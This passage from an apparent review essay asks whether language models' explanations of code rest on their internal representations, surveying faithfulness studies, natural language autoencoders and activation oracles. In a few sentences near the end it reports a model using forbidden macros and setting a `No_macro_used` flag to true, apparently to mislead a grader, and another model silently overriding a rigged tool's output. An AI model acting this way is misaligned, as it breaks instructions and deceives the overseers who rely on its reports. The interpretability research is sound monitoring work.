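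In one experiment, Bhan and colleagues intervened on the explanations themselves by adding a direction that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations about two-step questions faithful by their measure, so free-text explanations can respond to changes in activations. But the direction is the same for every question, so the experiment can't show that an explanation mentioning Bergman drew on a representation of Bergman.

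### The right information behind the wrong prose

An experiment on code shows that finding the right information in the activations behind an explanation's words isn't enough to establish that the explanation draws on it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to explain short programs. An extra training objective rewarded activations from which a simple classifier could read facts about the code, such as which algorithm it used and how its running time grew with input size. The classifier scored 98.6% using activations from the explanation's tokens.

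The explanations were still wrong. Given a selection sort, which puts a list in order, a model wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a separate field, it labelled the running time correctly, which contradicted the explanation. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for picking one of the three options at random. Increasing the weight of the extra objective 10,000-fold made no difference, because that objective affected the activations but didn't reward the model for writing the right words.

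The researchers deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, which partly accounts for the false explanations the models wrote. The experiment shows that correct information and false text can occur at the same tokens, but it provides little evidence of how often they do in models trained on explanations people wrote about real code.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

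The main positive evidence comes from a study of behaviour, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues reasoned that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's other decisions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on health, business and moral questions, none of which involved code.

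A model might have to say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It then predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

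gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the predictor's accuracy. If an explanation raises A from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% for the worst model to 36.5% for the best.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whatever its source, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family.

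| Family of models | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped the predictor more than other models' explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, since the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, and those models had no access to the activations of the model being predicted.

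For the models whose rates the study lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

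A similar test on code would measure how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, not whether it describes the program correctly. If a function named `largest` does not return the largest item, but a model explains that it does and predicts 3 for [3, 1, 2] and 8 for [8, 5], the explanation would score well despite being wrong. Both the explanation and the predictions might come from the function's name. The test would be more informative on programs without helpful or misleading names, where a shared cue could less easily produce consistent answers.

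### Models trained to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about its own internals, using experiments on the network to determine the correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained models to answer questions about what a given direction in the activations responds to, how patching the activations changes the output, and whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the model's answer. The patching questions used facts such as which country Paris is the capital of, and the hints accompanied multiple-choice questions. The experiments did not test explanations of programs.

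The table shows how often different explainers got the complete result right for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Effect of a patch | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary explanations. Removing the hint changed the model's answer in about half of the test cases, but without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

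A model's advantage over other models in explaining itself depends on how similar they are to it. When Llama 3.1 8B described what its own directions respond to, a judge model scored its descriptions 76.2 out of 100. Two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the same directions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger, scored 63.9, then 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activations. This fits the argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage comes from already working in the right representational space.

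The trained explainer also describes a frozen copy of the model as it was before the training, so it isn't strictly explaining itself. (Natural language autoencoders take another route and translate activations into text directly.)

### Controls that could prove the claim wrong

Several kinds of evidence can make an explanation look grounded in the model's representation of the program when it isn't. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that each favourable result needs a control that removes the specific information under test but keeps the rest of the procedure as similar as possible. Under this standard, only the effect beyond that control counts as evidence.

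He tried the standard on multiple-choice questions, not code, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, three of the models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, the models rarely mentioned the expert. This doesn't show whether the expert's opinion influenced the explanation, because a model can use information without mentioning it.

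Eftekharizadeh looked for that influence inside the models in three ways, and each produced a number that could have passed for evidence:

| Test | Encouraging result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parts of the network that matter most | On one set of questions, the top parts had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | Repeat on a separate set | The ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2 |
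| Copy activations from the answering run into the explaining run | The likely next words shifted by 0.194 | Copy from a run in which the expert chose another option | They shifted by 0.189 |
| Erase a direction that encodes the expert's choice | A measurable effect on the likely next words | Erase a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled choices | 61% to 76% of the same effect |

The direction in the last row predicted the relevant differences in activations with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but erasing it had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The direction outperformed a random direction with typical geometry, so a researcher who used only that common control would have reported a success.

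A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edit to the expert's choice was about three times as large as the edit in one control and twelve times as large as in the other. That difference in size could explain why the model passed. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not establish that the explanations use the expert's choice. He does not conclude that the models ignore it, and information could reach the explanation by a route he didn't test.

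For `largest`, this standard would add two controls to the test that patches in activations from a differently written maximum-finding program. Neither a patch from another minimum-finding program nor an equally large edit along a direction fitted to scrambled labels should change the word "smallest". The researcher would also have to read the whole explanation, because in Eftekharizadeh's tests, edits that shifted the probabilities slightly almost never changed the text.

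If the explanation doesn't change after the edit, the model may have ignored its representation, or it may have reread the `<` in the prompt and corrected itself. Christensen and colleagues dealt with this problem by hiding the example program before the model wrote new code, and a researcher could do the same before asking for an explanation. But the model could then use only what it had stored, so a success would show that it can base an explanation on a representation, but not that it does so when the code is visible.

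### How much an explanation counts as evidence

Some statements in an explanation are better evidence than others of how a model represents the program. Take the renamed version of `largest` that starts with `best = 0`. If a model states, without first writing out a run, that the function returns 0 for every list of positive numbers, it has probably worked this out from several lines together, unless it remembers a similar bug. It might do this only while writing the explanation, having stored nothing about it when it first read the code. Even then, it would be doing more than paraphrasing the lines, because the statement would depend on a representation of what they do together.

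The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured also show that, on average, a model's explanations of its decisions carry information about how it will decide similar cases. Code could be a good setting for this, because a correct description of a function applies to every input and a researcher can generate as many new inputs as they like.

A reader usually can't tell whether an explanation draws on the model's representation of the program or only repeats what the names and comments suggest. When the names, comments and code agree, both kinds of explanation may use the same words. A misleading name can cause errors in both the explanation and the model's predictions, so asking the model to check itself may only produce a second wrong statement that supports the first. Another model's explanation has the same weakness if it relies on the same name.

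Studies of the models' internals also don't cover ordinary explanations of code. Those on code cover only one-word verdicts, counts of bugs, and small models trained on mismatched text. The studies with free-text explanations and better controls used other subjects. An explanation that correctly describes an unusual result is therefore reasonable evidence that the model worked something out about the program. "Returns the smallest item" is hardly any evidence when the function is called `smallest`, because the model could have relied on the name.

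## Can activations be translated into words directly?

An explanation that a model writes may leave out or contradict what its activations encode. An activation verbalizer is a model that turns another model's activations into a text description, which offers a way to check what they encode without asking for an explanation. Suppose a verbalizer received an activation from the end of `largest([3, 1, 2])` and described a function that returns 1. This would suggest that the activation encodes that result, even if the original model then wrote that the function returns the largest item.

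A probe can detect only the property that a researcher trained it to detect, while a verbalizer can describe any property. But a verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions may be guesses.

### From an activation to text and back

Training a verbalizer is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid needing one by using a round trip from an activation to words and back, similar to the round trip that tests explanations of code. They built these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

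An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The researchers take an activation h from one layer and one text position, and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a few short passages about it. The second part, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Its attempt is ĥ, and training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

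loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to h. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from always guessing h̄.

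The loss doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style, so some of the descriptions' form comes from Claude's guesses.

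### Editing the description to change the model

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so a researcher can edit a description, convert it back into an activation, and use that to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme.

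The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and made related changes such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

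The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment partly avoids this problem because its edit didn't name any number for the model to repeat. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit.

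### Details that the verbalizer invents

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several text positions were more reliable. So they read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by another method.

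This limitation matters for programs because a theme like "code that searches a list" fits both versions of `largest`. A verbalizer is more likely to get details wrong, such as the comparison that determines whether the result is 1 or 3.

More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, and the reconstructor helped only a little in finding them. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

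The summaries used for the warm start also affect how often an NLA's claims are true. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of an NLA with ordinary summaries, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. When every summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, that useless sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of the reinforcement learning. False details that still carried some information about the text were much harder to remove. The experiment used a small model and a small training set, and the Claude NLAs make true claims more often.

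Another type of verbalizer, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about activations and has the same weakness. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem from its activations, before the model wrote anything. This task is similar to predicting what `largest([3, 1, 2])` is about to return. The oracle made up answers regardless of the problem.

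Asking an oracle the same question several times helps identify its reliable answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested oracles on models trained to conceal a secret word. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold.

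Rewarding true claims is another option. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added this reward briefly at the end of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes first training a model to rebuild the source text from an activation. That could make descriptions more accurate about the prompt, which is different from revealing what the model has worked out from it.

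### A good reconstruction can include a false sentence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't force descriptions to be faithful. But as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, the reconstruction score is still the number reported for NLAs and the main criterion their users apply.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score tests the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic vocabulary an activation responds to, then adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to deliver bad news. If the vocabulary is enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about the model's purpose could be false without lowering the score, as long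 as its wording doesn't move the reconstruction far from the original.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme experiment doesn't answer this objection. Changing the description changed what the model wrote, but they say this evidence came from intervening on the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and NLAs are still useful for proposing what to test.

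Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the problem in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He checked which of two descriptions the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The original description came closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had a model change a single claim in the original, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closer than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

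An NLA could reconstruct an activation well whether its description contained "returns the smallest item" or "returns the largest item", which differ by one word. Changing one token in a description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation.

Denamganaï's test relies on the verbalizer's original description being true, but verbalizers invent details. If "trademark" was already wrong, the test compared two false claims, and there was no reason for the original to do better. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. It also comes from only 35 conversations and one NLA.

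### Could the description come from the prompt alone?

Even a correct description may reveal nothing about the model beyond the text it was given. The activations at the end of a prompt carry a lot of information about it, so a verbalizer could recover the text of `largest([3, 1, 2])` from them, work out the answer itself and write "returns 1". The description would be correct even if the original model never computed the 1.

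In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with two older methods. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The verbalizers had to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from activations recorded while a model read about the country. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without the activations.

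| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT, a trained verbalizer | Activations from every position in the text | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Each score is the average accuracy across six kinds of question. Neither method beat the ordinary model, so success on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer extracts privileged information from the activations.

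The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations, and gave an ordinary model only the rebuilt text. This method scored 0.82 on the currency questions, compared with 0.79 for LIT. It did worse than LIT on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84), but the two were comparable on most kinds of question. In a further experiment, the verbalizer had information that the model under study lacked, and it often answered from that information.

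The usual tests couldn't detect whether verbalizers read privileged information, so these results leave open the possibility that they sometimes do. An NLA also receives a single activation, so recovering a whole prompt is harder for it than for LIT. Bauer and colleagues tried to write better questions for training their oracles. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, using activations from the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone.

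### Evidence of something beyond the text

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations evidently encoded clues that the model didn't use when it answered from the document. But the clues were also in the text, where Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, found many of them.

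The descriptions were less helpful for explaining why a model had made a mistake. In one test, a judge read an NLA description and had to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

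The strongest evidence of privileged information comes from comparing two models on the same text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, then gave the difference to the original model's NLA. The NLA's descriptions named the secret word for most of these models. The prompts never mentioned the word, so the NLA can't have taken it from them. However, the NLA named a few words, such as "book", for every model, so its successes on those words are weak evidence.

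In Qwen2.5-7B, extra training on such differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8%, measured on words left out of that training. In Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The same researchers found that an NLA can describe the result of simple arithmetic on activations. They took the activations for "king", subtracted those for "man" and added those for "woman", then did the same with thousands of similar combinations. Between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word. NLAs did less well at identifying broader changes in behaviour, such as those caused by training on bad medical advice. Their average grade was 2.67 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models and 3.55 for the best method.

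For `largest`, a researcher could subtract the activations of the version with `>` from those of the version with `<`, and check whether the description of the difference mentions a minimum. As with patching, the researcher would have to rule out that the difference contains only the symbol.

### Activations taken from code

Several of these papers include activations from code or coding tasks, but none compares a description with the known state of a running program.

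Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the network found features for a number ending in 91. This is a good check of a description against a value inside the model, and the closest they come to checking one against the state of a program, but the value belonged to the user's arithmetic problem.

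Their experiment on even numbers also included a one-line program. The system prompt defined the reward as `reward(x)=0.2*(x%2==0)`, which is 0.2 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. The NLA correctly described even numbers as rewarded, and editing that part of the description changed the model's choices. So an NLA can describe what one short line of code does. But the function had a descriptive name and used a very familiar test for evenness, so the model didn't need to trace the code.

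The other examples concern the model's situation. In one, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a script that used macros, which its instructions had forbidden, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model meant to mislead a grader. In others, descriptions of activations from software repair tasks named the benchmark. These examples don't show whether the model represented what the code would do.

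Solving math problems is a closer comparison to running a program. When models had to answer easy competition problems immediately, descriptions from openly available NLAs sometimes included intermediate values. When Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of a line through two points, a description of its activations contained both the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. But this was unreliable, and the verbalizer might have recovered only the problem and the answer, then inferred the steps.

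Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem with longer training. Descriptions named a plausible method for solving maths problems more often early in training than later, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest the method may contribute too little to reconstruction to be worth including. Descriptions could omit a running value in a loop for the same reason.

A researcher studying a specialised code model would probably also have to train a new NLA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version with extensive further training on code.

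### What a test on `largest` would require

Suppose a model reads `largest([3, 1, 2])`, and a verbalizer describes the model's activation just before the answer. The description should give the value of `best` as 1, although the function's name suggests 3. Across many lists, it should give the smallest item, and switch to the largest when `<` is changed to `>` in the code.

Mentioning 1 isn't enough, because 1 is in the prompt. The researcher could change the last line to `return best + 40`. The function would then return 41, while a reader who trusted the name would expect 43. Neither number appears in the code or the list.

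The description must also beat one that a model writes from the prompt alone. A strong model could read this code and work out 41, so a correct description wouldn't show that the activation held the number. Runs are more informative when a description based on the activations could differ from one based on the prompt. If the model under study wrongly answers 43, its activations may have held 41 at an earlier layer, as Chen and colleagues found for many wrong answers from a small code model, or they may never have held it. The prompt is the same in both cases, so only a description that draws on the activations could distinguish them. A probe could check the description independently.

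Another way to separate the two is to keep the prompt the same and edit only the part of the activation that encodes the value, as Shih and colleagues did with their lists of moves. If the description then gives the edited value, the verbalizer can't have computed it from the code. An equally large edit in a random direction should not change the value in the description.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the Claude NLAs read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the value might be at another layer or position.

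Passing the test would show that the activations represent a result of the program. To find out whether the model's own explanation is based on that representation, a researcher could change "smallest" to "largest" throughout the verbalizer's description, convert the edit into a change in the activations, and ask the model to explain the function. The explanation should then change, and the model's predicted output should change from 41 to 43, even though the edit contains neither number.
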